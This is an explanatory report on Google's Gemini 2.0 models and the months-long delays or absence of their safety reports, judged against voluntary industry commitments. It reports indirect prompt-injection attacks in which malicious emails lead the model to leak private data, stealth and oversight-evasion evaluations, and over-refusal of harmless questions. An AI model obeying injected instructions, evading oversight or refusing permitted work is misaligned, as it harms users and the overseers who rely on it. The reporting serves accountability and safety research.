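# Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Google's missing safety reports, December 2024 to February 2025

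## What did Google release between December 2024 and February 2025?

Gemini is Google's family of large AI models, and also the name of its public chat app for using them. Between 11 December 2024 and 25 February 2025, Google released four main models in the second generation, Gemini 2.0: 2.0 Flash, a fast general-purpose model; 2.0 Flash Thinking, the company's first reasoning model; 2.0 Pro, the new flagship; and 2.0 Flash-Lite, a cheaper relative of Flash. Flash, Flash Thinking and Pro first appeared as "experimental" models. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's design, intended uses, limits and test results. The earliest known card for a Gemini 2.0 model covers 2.0 Flash and is dated 15 April 2025. A technical report on the wider family followed in June. However, TechCrunch's *Google releases its own ‘reasoning’ AI model* (2024) mentions a model card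 for Flash Thinking at its launch, so some shorter description may have existed then.

Google introduced the first Gemini models in December 2023 and built them to work with text, images, audio, video and code together. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the new generation as the basis for "agents", systems that plan several steps ahead and act for a user under supervision. People could use the models in the Gemini app, which had a free tier and a paid one, then called Gemini Advanced. Developers could try them in Google AI Studio, a website for prototyping, or build them into their own software through the Gemini API, which lets other programs call the models. Business customers could use them through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform.

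### Where model cards come from

The model card is older than the current chatbots, and the idea came largely from inside Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- to two-page record. They presented the paper at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in Atlanta in January 2019, and eight of the nine authors gave Google email addresses. They complained that faults in commercial systems were found only after the systems were in use. They cited, for example, Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student who found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face and then, with other researchers, showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on marginalized groups.

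"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a card that names a model's developer, date and version, its intended uses and the uses to avoid. The card then covers the test data, the choice of metrics and the results, broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type, and ends with ethical considerations and caveats. The cards were meant to help software developers choose between models, policymakers see how a system might fail, and people affected by a model's output seek remedies. The paper did not ask companies to reveal trade secrets, and it acknowledged that details of the training data might be impossible to provide.

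"Model Cards for Model Reporting" deals mostly with unequal error rates rather than the biological and cyber risks that later safety reports cover, but it is directly relevant to the timing of those reports. Mitchell and colleagues objected that people had no way to understand a model's effects before using it, and a card that arrives months after the model does little to solve that problem.

### Experimental, preview, generally available

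Google uses release labels to show developers how far they can rely on a model. In its developer documentation of early 2025, Google said experimental models were not for production use, meaning use in finished products that customers depend on. Google could swap one experimental model for another without notice, and it did not guarantee that any of them would become stable. It said it released them to gather feedback, get updates to developers quickly, and "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". All API users had access to them.

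Google made 2.0 Flash generally available in February 2025 and told developers that they could now build production applications with the model.

Google's "preview" and "experimental" labels overlapped in the winter of 2024–25. The early-2025 documentation treated experimental models as a kind of preview, and the AI Studio menu listed them under "preview". Google announced Flash-Lite as a "public preview" model but listed it in the API changelog as an "experimental public preview model", and described 2.0 Pro there in nearly the same terms. The only firm distinction was between generally available models and all others, and it did not indicate the size of a model's audience. By October 2026, Google allowed production use of preview models, with at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing one, but still called experimental models typically unsuitable for production.

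### How Flash Thinking worked

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes a pass through the network. Earlier Gemini models started answering immediately, which limited how much computation they could apply to a hard problem. According to Google's June 2025 technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, Google trained its thinking models to use extra computation before answering, up to tens of thousands of passes in a "thinking" stage. It did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. During the thinking stage, the model writes out intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the text from which it generates the next. It can therefore split a problem up, or drop an approach that fails, before answering.

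Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's reasoning makes its answers slower and longer. In his launch-day notes, *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"*, the developer Simon Willison (2024) gave the model a harder variant of the puzzle about ferrying a goat, a lettuce and a wolf across a river, and got back 2,277 tokens. He also tried one of Google's demonstrations, a diagram of a circle of radius 3 overlapping a right triangle with its right angle at the circle's centre. The model correctly gave the overlap as 9π/4, a quarter of the circle. But when Willison asked for a drawing in code, some of the model's reasoning spilled into the start of the answer and broke the file. TechCrunch also found that it miscounted the letter R in "strawberry".

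Other companies had released reasoning models before Google. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *Google unveils new AI model with ‘stronger reasoning capabilities’* (2024), and Willison also counted two Chinese models, Qwen's QwQ and a preview version of DeepSeek-R1. Flash Thinking stood out because users could read its reasoning. OpenAI did not fully show o1's reasoning, according to the news site Maginative. Google displayed Flash Thinking's thoughts in a separate panel in AI Studio, and in December its API also returned them to developers with the answer. Albergotti (2024), in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 ‘reasoning’ AI model*, called this an "audit trail" that might help make models safer.

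Google advertised the January version as less likely to produce contradictions between its thoughts and its answer, so the December model's written reasoning had not always matched its conclusion. Google also reduced developers' access to the thoughts. Its documentation page *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* explains that by late January the API left them out unless a developer asked for them. By March Google had stopped returning them through the API altogether, though AI Studio still displayed them.

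Google released the January version 33 days after the first. Abner Li's *Updated Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model now available* gave Google's scores for it as 73.3% on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, and 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The newsletter article *Gemini Thinks Faster* described Google as gaining ground on o1 and DeepSeek-R1, though its headline said the new version beat DeepSeek's model.

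### The releases in order

The table draws on Google's API changelog and announcements, and on Google's *Release-opmerkingen*, the release notes for the Gemini app.

| Date | Model | Label | Access | Limits and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | 2.0 Flash | Experimental | Developers; all users of the Gemini app, on the web first | Text, image, audio and video input; text output, with speech and images for early-access partners only |
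| 17 December 2024 | Gemini-exp-1206, an early 2.0 Pro | Experimental | Gemini Advanced subscribers | No real-time information in the app |
| 19 December 2024 | 2.0 Flash Thinking | Experimental | AI Studio and the API | 32,000 tokens in, 8,000 out; text and image input, text output; no search or code execution |
| 21 January 2025 | 2.0 Flash Thinking, second version | Experimental | AI Studio and the API, free to test | 1 million tokens; code execution; longer output |
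| 5 February 2025 | 2.0 Flash | Generally available | Developers and business customers; already the app's main model | 1 million tokens; text output |
| 5 February 2025 | 2.0 Pro | Experimental | Developers; Gemini Advanced subscribers | 2 million tokens; code execution |
| 5 February 2025 | 2.0 Flash-Lite | Public preview | AI Studio and Vertex AI | 1 million tokens; text output |
| 5 February 2025 | 2.0 Flash Thinking | Experimental | All users of the Gemini app, free | Visible thoughts; a second variant connected to YouTube, Maps and Search |
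| 25 February 2025 | 2.0 Flash-Lite | Generally available | The API and Vertex AI | 1 million tokens |

The token figures from 21 January onwards refer to the context window, which is the amount of material a model can process at once. Google equates 32,000 tokens with about 50 pages of text and 1 million with about 1,500, so between December and January Flash Thinking's capacity grew from a long article to several books.

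Google's documentation lists Gemini-exp-1206 as a version of 2.0 Pro, and paying subscribers could select it in the app seven weeks before Google announced 2.0 Pro by name. Google called the February version its best yet for coding and complex prompts. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.0 model family expands with Flash-Lite and Pro* relayed the company's benchmark results: 91.8% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 44.3% on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts without internet access. On SimpleQA, 2.0 Flash scored 29.9% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 30.1%. 2.0 Pro was Google's strongest general model on most of the tests the company reported, but Google still offered it only as an experiment.

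A model's label had little to do with how many people could use it. Every user of the Gemini app could use 2.0 Flash from the day Google announced it. On 30 January, Google began powering the app with an updated 2.0 Flash, six days before declaring it generally available to developers. Flash Thinking became available to the same users on 5 February, when Google's *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app* announced it and called it the world's best model, though Google warned users that these experimental models were early previews and might make mistakes.

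No reliable figure exists for the app's audience in those exact weeks, but Gemini had 90 million monthly users in October 2024 and 350 million in March 2025, according to a slide in an American antitrust case described in 9to5Google's *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing*. Daily users rose from 9 million to 35 million. These figures cover all Gemini users, only some of whom will have picked Flash Thinking from the menu. On 13 March, Google began running Deep Research, a feature that compiles long reports from the web, on Flash Thinking and opened it to free users. 9to5Google's *Google rolling out latest Gemini 2.0 models, free Deep Research* (2025) reported that the app no longer named the model behind the feature, so a person could by then be relying on an experimental model without having chosen one.

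### What became of 2.0 Pro and Flash Thinking

Neither Flash Thinking nor 2.0 Pro became generally available. Google's changelog, which runs to October 2026, lists no general release of either model, and the app still labelled both as experimental in mid-March 2025. On 4 November 2025, Google announced that it would shut down Flash Thinking on 2 December and 2.0 Pro on 9 December. By then, Flash Thinking had been experimental for almost a year, and 2.0 Pro for nine months under its own name.

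The shutdown notice in the changelog listed no replacements, but Gemini 2.5 Pro took over the work of both 2.0 Pro and Flash Thinking. Google released it on 25 March 2025, less than seven weeks after 2.0 Pro, as a flagship model with thinking on by default. It too began as an experimental release, first for subscribers and four days later for all users of the app. Google declared it stable on 17 June 2025, together with 2.5 Flash, a smaller model that could also think before answering. The technical report traces the training method of the 2.5 models back to Flash Thinking, which it calls "the original experimental thinking model". The two Gemini 2.0 models that did reach general availability, Flash and Flash-Lite, stayed in service until 1 June 2026.

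## What did Google publish about the safety of these models, and when?

Google's launch posts for the Gemini 2.0 models contained no safety test results. The first results came in March 2025, in a research paper on cyberattacks that covered 2.0 Flash. Model cards for 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.0 Flash followed in April, and the technical report in June. Google lists no card for 2.0 Pro or 2.0 Flash Thinking. A few results for 2.0 Pro are public because Google used that model as a baseline for its successor. The technical report has no safety results for Flash Thinking.

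### The launch posts

The December post that Pichai introduced has a section on safety near the end. It was written by Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini. They described an "exploratory and gradual approach" with risk assessments, safety training and help from trusted testers and outside experts. Three of their five examples concerned Gemini 2.0 itself. An internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Committee, had helped to identify risks. The model's reasoning had improved Google's AI-assisted red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which could now also generate training data to correct the faults it found. Google would also keep evaluating and training the model on images and audio. The other two examples concerned Project Astra and Project Mariner, prototype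 assistants open only to trusted testers.

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu reported no results from any of this work. They did not say how often 2.0 Flash broke Google's content rules, whether it did so more often than Gemini 1.5, or whether anyone had tested it for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The post did include performance figures, such as Mariner's 83.5% on a test of real-world web tasks.

Google's post of 5 February 2025 had two short paragraphs on safety for the whole 2.0 range. Google said it had used Gemini to critique its own answers during reinforcement learning, and that this improved the handling of sensitive prompts. It also said it was using automated red teaming to look for security weaknesses, including indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is likely to retrieve, such as an email. Google gave no figures for either claim.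 A benchmark table in the same post compared five models, including 2.0 Pro, in ten areas from coding to video analysis, but did not cover safety.

Google had published more about the previous generation. Its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 included results from hacking tests, which Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) repeats for comparison. Google had also given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, for evaluation, according to Nolan and Kahn's Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025).

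OpenAI's record was mixed. It had published a system card, its longer version of a model card, for o1 by the end of December 2024, the month Google released Flash Thinking. But Nolan and Kahn noted that OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research agent, which shares a name with Google's feature, weeks after releasing the product. Google published its cards for the 2.0 models months after releasing the models.

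### A hacking test in March

The earliest known dangerous-capability results for a Gemini 2.0 model, from tests of whether it could help cause severe harm, are for 2.0 Flash. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested the experimental version on 50 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player uses hacking skills to find a hidden piece of text. Pattern Labs, an outside firm, supplied the challenges from a private library. For each challenge, the model received a goal and a description of the target, and could issue up to 30 commands. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the simplest, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 at medium difficulty and one of 12 hard ones.

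The model succeeded most often at staying hidden during and after an attack (40%) and least often at exploiting vulnerabilities (6.25%). It often made simple syntax errors or got stuck trying small variations on an approach that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities".

That result is reassuring, and detailed enough for other researchers to dispute. But it covers only one kind of harm, and anyone wondering whether 2.0 Flash was safe would have had to look for it in a paper about test design. The announcement on DeepMind's website, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2 April 2025), referred to "present-day AI models" without naming Gemini 2.0 Flash or giving its scores.

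### The cards of April 2025

Google seems to have published the Flash-Lite card first. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates it 10 April 2025, five days before the 2.0 Flash card. Google had released the stable version of Flash-Lite on 25 February, 44 days before the date of its card, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite*. The index does not distinguish publication from updates, so Google may have posted an earlier version of the Flash-Lite card. The index date for the 2.0 Flash card matches the publication date on the card itself.

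Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) on 15 April 2025, 125 days after the model's experimental release and 69 days after general availability. The first half covers the architecture in outline, the training data in broad categories, the hardware, and scores on 13 benchmarks. The benchmark table still labels Flash-Lite a public preview, a stage it had left in February, so Google probably reused the table from the February launch.

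The new information is in the safety section, where Google compared 2.0 Flash with Gemini 1.5 Pro on five automated tests. Violations of its content policies fell by 1.0 percentage point on text prompts, and by the same amount across multiple languages, but rose by 1.5 points on image prompts. The tone of the model's refusals improved by 1.5 points, and its ability to follow instructions while remaining safe did not change. Google left out the underlying rates, so readers of the card cannot tell whether a one-point fall was a large improvement, as it would be from a rate of 2%, or a trivial one, as it would be from 40%.

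Evaluators from outside the development team also found that 2.0 Flash had lower violation rates than 1.5 Pro in most formats but slightly higher ones on images. Google described the overall rates as low and named over-refusal and tone as the model's main safety limitations. The model sometimes declined harmless questions such as "Do I sound Italian?", and its refusals could still come across as preachy.

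Google also listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind's policy for testing its strongest models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Google gave no results from these evaluations and did not mention the hacking scores that Rodriguez and colleagues had already published. It promised a technical report for each model family and further reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences".

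Google wrote in the card that it had run a range of evaluations and red-teaming exercises before release. If it had completed everything on its list by then, it already had the results when the model came out, so the time needed for testing does not explain the delay.

### What the technical report added

Google published the technical report on 17 June 2025, 188 days after 2.0 Flash came into use. It defined a "Gemini 2.X" family of four models: 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. The table shows the report's automated safety results for the two 2.0 models beside those from the April card. Improvements have a minus sign for violations and a plus sign for tone and helpfulness.

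| Automated test | 2.0 Flash, April card | 2.0 Flash, June report | 2.0 Flash-Lite, June report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Text violations (June: English only) | −1.0% | −12.7% | −14.3% |
| Multilingual violations | −1.0% | −7.8% | −7.3% |
| Image-to-text violations | +1.5% | +5.2% | +4.6% |
| Tone | +1.5% | +1.5% | +8.4% |
| Helpfulness or instruction following | No change | −13.2% | −19.7% |

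The April and June results for 2.0 Flash differ twelvefold, but the difference doesn't measure a gain in safety, because Google compared the model with 1.5 Pro in April and with the smaller 1.5 Flash in June. Google had also updated the two text tests in the meantime to cover more safety problems, and warned that the new results "are not comparable" with those in past reports or cards. Both documents report fewer violations on text and more on images. Google added in June that it had found nothing "egregious" among the image failures.

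In June, Google called the 2.0 models "substantially safer" than the 1.5 models, but acknowledged that they refused many kinds of harmless requests. Those refusals may account for some of the fall in violations, since a model that declines more requests has fewer chances to break a rule.

Google's automated red teaming uses some Gemini models to write hostile prompts and others to judge the answers, then uses the scores to improve the attacks. Google reported a 25.2% rate of dangerous-content violations for 2.0 Flash, compared with 38.3% for 1.5 Flash and 43.5% for 1.5 Pro. These rates were measured under attack and are weak evidence about ordinary use. The rate of unhelpful answers also fell, from 9.5% for 1.5 Flash to 8.1% for 2.0 Flash, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in helpfulness in the table above.

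The most worrying results concern indirect prompt injection, which Google had mentioned at the February launch. Google tested three kinds of attack, each using malicious emails to make the model leak a user's private information. They succeeded against 2.0 Flash in 68.0%, 67.2% and 98.4% of simulated cases. The rates for 1.5 Flash work out at 96.2%, 84.4% and 82.2%, so the new model did better against the first two attacks but worse against the third, which used creative scenarios such as role-play. Google linked the higher rate for the third attack to the model's greater capability. Flash-Lite leaked less than 2.0 Flash in two of the three attacks, but Google attributed this to weaker abilities rather than stronger defences.

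When Google published these numbers, developers had already been allowed to build finished products, including agents, on 2.0 Flash for 132 days. Anyone connecting the model to an inbox would have had good reason to want the numbers sooner.

Google also said in the report that its 2.0 and 2.5 models made fewer unfounded inferences about people in images than before, but tended to make more of them about people with lighter skin. It gave no figures, and the 2.0 Flash model card has none of the group-by-group results that Mitchell and colleagues had called for.

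Google also disclosed in June that no outside group had yet tested the Flash models under its External Safety Testing Program. It reserves the programme for its most capable models and had used it only on 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. The "external experts" mentioned in the December launch post may have worked on the prototypes, or may have worked outside this programme.

### 2.0 Pro as a baseline

Google left 2.0 Pro out of the 2.X family. The model appears in the index of model cards only in a footnote, where Google DeepMind explains that it released 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". This is a weak reason for not having a card, because Google published one for 2.5 Pro before that model became generally available.

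The public results for 2.0 Pro come from documents about 2.5 Pro. In the first version of the 2.5 Pro model card, dated 16 April 2025, Google said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". By 9 May it had added dangerous-capability results to the card, with 2.0 Pro as a comparison. It also used 2.0 Pro as a comparison in the June technical report.

The May card also shows how much Google relied on its unpublished tests of Gemini 2.0. The Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google sets a lower alert threshold for each level. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next round of testing will not reach the critical level. Google said that, based on its Gemini 2.0 results, it had not expected Gemini 2.5 to reach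 any critical level. This implies that Gemini 2.0 had stayed below the alert thresholds, but Google's tables of verdicts cover only 2.5 Pro.

Some findings about the older generation can be pieced together:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** 2.5 Pro gave more accurate and detailed answers, but Google noted that people could already have obtained many of the same ideas from Gemini 2.0, sometimes with a single prompt. It judged that no current Gemini model could consistently take someone through the key stages of causing such harm.
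- **Hacking, older tests.** The 2.0 models had done so well on the easy and medium challenges that the 2.5 models could show little improvement. The hard challenges defeated both generations.
- **Hacking, newer tests.** Google omitted five challenges from 2.0 Pro's results and warned that they were "not directly comparable". It also gave 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and the other models 10 to 30, and counted a single success as a solution. Part of 2.5 Pro's lead may therefore come from its extra attempts.
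- **Stealth and situational awareness.** These tests measure whether a model can evade oversight and understand its own circumstances. Google ran them on Gemini 2.0, then improved them before testing 2.5 Pro. Google called the two sets of results "incomparable" and gave only the new ones.

DeepMind described the revised stealth tests in a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues. Google calls the paper "upcoming" in one passage of the May card and cites it as published in another, so it came out too late to fill the gap before the April cards. Outside groups also tested 2.0 Pro, but Google's technical report describes their findings only for 2.5 Pro.

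Even less documentation is available for Flash Thinking. TechCrunch mentioned a model card at its launch, but Google's index doesn't list one. The technical report gives only the model's mathematics, science and coding scores, in a chart. Its successors, the 2.5 models, tended to break content policies slightly more often when their thinking was visible. Google gave no equivalent figure for Flash Thinking, whose thoughts had been visible to users of the Gemini app since February.

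### The delays in days

For 2.0 Flash, the table measures the time until Google published the model card, although the hacking paper came out about a month earlier. The figures for 2.0 Pro are upper limits because Google added the comparison to the 2.5 Pro card sometime between 16 April and 9 May.

| Model | Release | First document | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash | Experimental, 11 December 2024 | Model card, 15 April 2025 | 125 |
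| 2.0 Flash | General availability, 5 February 2025 | Model card, 15 April 2025 | 69 |
| 2.0 Flash-Lite | Public preview, 5 February 2025 | Model card, 10 April 2025 | 64 |
| 2.0 Flash-Lite | General availability, 25 February 2025 | Model card, 10 April 2025 | 44 |
| 2.0 Pro, early version (Gemini-exp-1206) | Experimental, in the app from 17 December 2024 | No card; comparison results for 2.0 Pro in the 2.5 Pro card by 9 May 2025 | Up to 143 |
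| 2.0 Pro | Experimental, 5 February 2025 | No card; comparison results in the 2.5 Pro card by 9 May 2025 | Up to 93 |
| 2.0 Flash Thinking | Experimental, 19 December 2024 | No card in Google's index; technical report of 17 June 2025, without safety results | 180 |

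## Did releasing them without reports break Google's promises?

Between July 2023 and May 2024, Google backed three voluntary agreements that called on AI companies to publish safety information about their most advanced models. None set a deadline for reports, so Google broke no explicit rule by publishing the model cards for 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite months after releasing the models. However, the agreements did not exempt experimental models, and Google's index lists no card for 2.0 Pro or Flash Thinking. Whether that broke a promise depends largely on how one reads the phrase "the current industry frontier" in the White House commitments.

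### What Google signed up to

The three texts are the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, and the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy database AGORA reproduces.

| | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
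|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More powerful than "the current industry frontier" | "The most advanced AI systems" | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models |
| What to publish | A report on each significant public release | A transparency report on each significant release | How the company assesses and manages severe risks; models' capabilities and limitations |
| Deadline for reports | None | None | None |
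| Exemption for experimental models | None | None | None |

Google was one of seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023. The companies promised reports covering their safety evaluations, including dangerous-capability results where it was responsible to disclose them, as well as each model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Google's launch posts for the 2.0 models contained no safety results, so they fell well short of that. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments remained in place after the next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

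The numbered commitment on reports in the White House text doesn't specify when they must be published. The closest thing to a deadline is in a statement of principles in the preamble, under which companies have a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public". This duty includes testing their systems and making the results public, which could be read strictly as requiring publication before release.

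Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the commitments, and they complained that the wording was often vague. They gave Google 76.7% for its public record on all eight commitments, the third-highest score among 16 companies. They counted only information available by the end of 2024, so the score is a poor guide to how Google handled Gemini 2.0.

In the G7 code, the governments of seven large democracies called on developers to publish "meaningful information for all new significant releases" and to keep it up to date. The information should be clear enough for users to interpret a system's output. It is less certain whether Google formally committed to this code. Nolan and Kahn count Google among the companies that committed to comply, while Wang and colleagues say companies did not sign the code the way they signed some national commitments.

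Google did report on its own compliance, in a questionnaire that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, published on 22 April 2025. Asked how its reports reflected significant new releases, Google (2025) pointed to its annual report on responsible AI. It added that it "regularly" published model cards and technical reports, and gave Gemini 1.5 as the example. Google had published the model card for 2.0 Flash a week before the questionnaire came out.

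At Seoul, Google and the other signatories agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they did so. They could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to explain how outsiders contributed to their assessments. The only deadline was for a general safety framework, which each company had to publish by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Google met it by publishing its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

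### Google's own rules in February 2025

In February 2025, the month it released 2.0 Pro and the stable version of 2.0 Flash, Google published two documents about how it handles AI risk. Neither contained a promise to publish safety results by the time a model came out.

Google's updated *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a short section on disclosure that mainly concerns governments. If a model reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google would "aim to" share information with the appropriate authorities. It might also consider telling other outside organisations. The section doesn't commit Google to telling the public anything.

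Google also said in the framework that if a model reached a critical capability level for misuse, it would make the model generally available only after an internal body had approved a safety case, an argument that Google had reduced the severe risks far enough. A footnote limits "general availability" to public releases meant for production use and without significant restrictions, so this check didn't cover experimental models, however many people could use them. Google could still put any deployment on hold while it worked on safeguards. The exemption for experimental models probably made no difference to Gemini 2.0, because Google later implied that those models had stayed below its alert thresholds.

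The other document is harder to reconcile with what Google did. Google said in its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) that it published model cards for its "most capable models" and its open models. In the month it released the report, Google told paying users of the Gemini app that they got priority access to "our most capable models", and gave them 2.0 Pro. By Google's own description, 2.0 Pro should therefore have had a card. The description gave no timetable and was not a pledge, but it was inaccurate for Google's flagship model at the time and remained so until Google withdrew the model.

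### Were the 2.0 models ahead of the "industry frontier"?

The White House commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 among the models then on the market. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments call for a report on any model more powerful than roughly GPT-4. If it means the day a new model is released, they call for a report only when that model is more powerful than every rival's.

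The fixed bar fits the wording better, because the examples are particular models. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine took the commitments to cover "the next generation" of models, meaning those more powerful than the ones on the list. A moving bar would also have a strange result, since a company that always came a close second would never have to publish anything. When eight more companies signed two months later, the administration changed the test. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the new signatories' commitments covered models more powerful than the company's own best. 2.0 Pro would very likely have met that test, but Google had signed the earlier version.

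All four 2.0 models, even Flash-Lite, almost certainly qualify if the threshold was fixed in July 2023, but if it changes over time, the answer differs by model.

In February, Google advertised 2.0 Flash Thinking as "currently ranked as the world's best model", without saying whose ranking it meant. If that was true, Google's promises covered the model on any reading. Independent judgements were less favourable. Lee (2025), in *Google's new "thinking" model isn't quite as good as o1*, tried the December version on brain teasers such as whether 100 pennies are worth more than three quarters. He found it far better than any model without a thinking stage, but slightly worse than OpenAI's o1.

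The January version also trailed o1, and was close to the frontier but not beyond it. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, and its *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)* ranks the model fourth of the 89 it tracked at the time of release. Flash Thinking scored 134, compared with 141 for the December version of o1 and 139 for DeepSeek-R1, released a day earlier. The gap was widest in programming. On one coding test, Flash Thinking got 18%, o1 62% and R1 57%. Epoch also lists a score of 57% for Flash Thinking on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test on which Google reported 74.2%. Differences in how each organisation ran the test may explain some of that discrepancy, but it is a reason not to use a developer's own figures to judge where the model stood.

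There is less evidence about 2.0 Pro, and most of it comes from Google. The company called it its best model for coding and complex prompts, and it did much better than DeepSeek-R1 on a test of factual recall. But Google didn't claim that 2.0 Pro led the world, and in the same announcement it said that Flash Thinking, a smaller model, did. That makes it hard to argue that Google thought 2.0 Pro was ahead of every other model. It probably wasn't, at least on problems where long reasoning helps.

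**2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite.** Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Feb 2025)* ranks the stable version of Flash 11th of 111 models at its release. Flash's score of 135 is one point above Flash Thinking's, so small differences on this index should not carry much weight. But 11th place is clearly below the frontier, and nobody would rank Flash-Lite higher.

On the fixed reading, Google owed a report for each of the four models, and it eventually published reports for two. The lack of a deadline doesn't excuse Google for 2.0 Pro and Flash Thinking, which it withdrew with no known safety report on either. On the moving reading, Google probably owed no reports for any of them, though to argue this it would have to disown its advertising for Flash Thinking.

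The Seoul threshold is lower, because a model need only match the most advanced ones to be covered. Google would struggle to argue that Gemini 2.0 fell below it. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published the day before 2.0 Pro was released, names Gemini 2.0 as an example of the "frontier models" the company evaluated under the framework. But the Seoul signatories promised less, agreeing only to be open about how they managed risk in general. Google could point to its framework and to the safety paragraphs in its launch posts. Its case is weakest on the promise to report limitations as well as capabilities. The launch posts gave many benchmark scores, but users of the experimental models were told little about limitations beyond a warning that the models might make mistakes.

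### The criticism of March and April 2025

There is little sign that anyone accused Google of breaking its commitments while it was releasing the 2.0 models. The accusation became prominent only after 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

Within days of Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, called it "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and argued that it broke both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Google had described the model as state of the art on many benchmarks, so by the company's own account, the commitments covered it. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety tests. This mattered more than usual because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and 2.5 Pro was supposed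 to be better than theirs. Google DeepMind had not replied to the newsletter's questions before publication.

Only part of this applies to Gemini 2.0. The argument about scope is much weaker, for the reasons above. Transformer's complaint that the 2.5 Pro announcement didn't contain the word "safety" doesn't apply, since Google discussed safety at the 2.0 launches, though only in general terms. But Transformer's point about verification applies in full. From December to March, people outside Google couldn't check how 2.0 Flash had done in safety tests, and had only the company's word that the tests existed.

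Google first responded on 2 April, when a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested 2.5 Pro before release and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". Around the same time, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had published no card because 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release. She said Google had already done safety testing and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

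Under Doshi's rule, 2.0 Pro and Flash Thinking wouldn't have needed model cards, because they never became generally available. But 2.0 Flash would have needed one, and it still had none when Doshi spoke, eight weeks after it became generally available.

Nolan and Kahn quoted two critics in their article of 9 April. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said that companies unable to keep even their most basic transparency promises were clearly releasing models too quickly. If they kept falling short, he thought, lawmakers would have to impose requirements they could not evade. His criticism applies to the 2.0 models at least as well as to 2.5 Pro, since Google published a model card for 2.5 Pro after about three weeks, while 2.0 Flash had gone four months without one.

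Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared the industry with makers of cars and planes, who aren't allowed to sell first and look into safety afterwards. Google says it tested before release, which directly answers her comparison, and it made the same claim about 2.0 Flash in that model's card. If that is true, only the publication was late, and the comparison is somewhat unfair. But a carmaker has to satisfy a regulator before it sells a car, whereas Google had only to satisfy itself. Testing before release meets the White House commitment on red teaming, but not the separate commitment to publish the results.

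Nolan and Kahn also raised a problem under the Seoul promise to explain the role of outsiders. Google had not answered when they asked whether British or American government testers had seen 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.0 had the same gap, because Google did not disclose until June which of those models had gone through its external testing programme.

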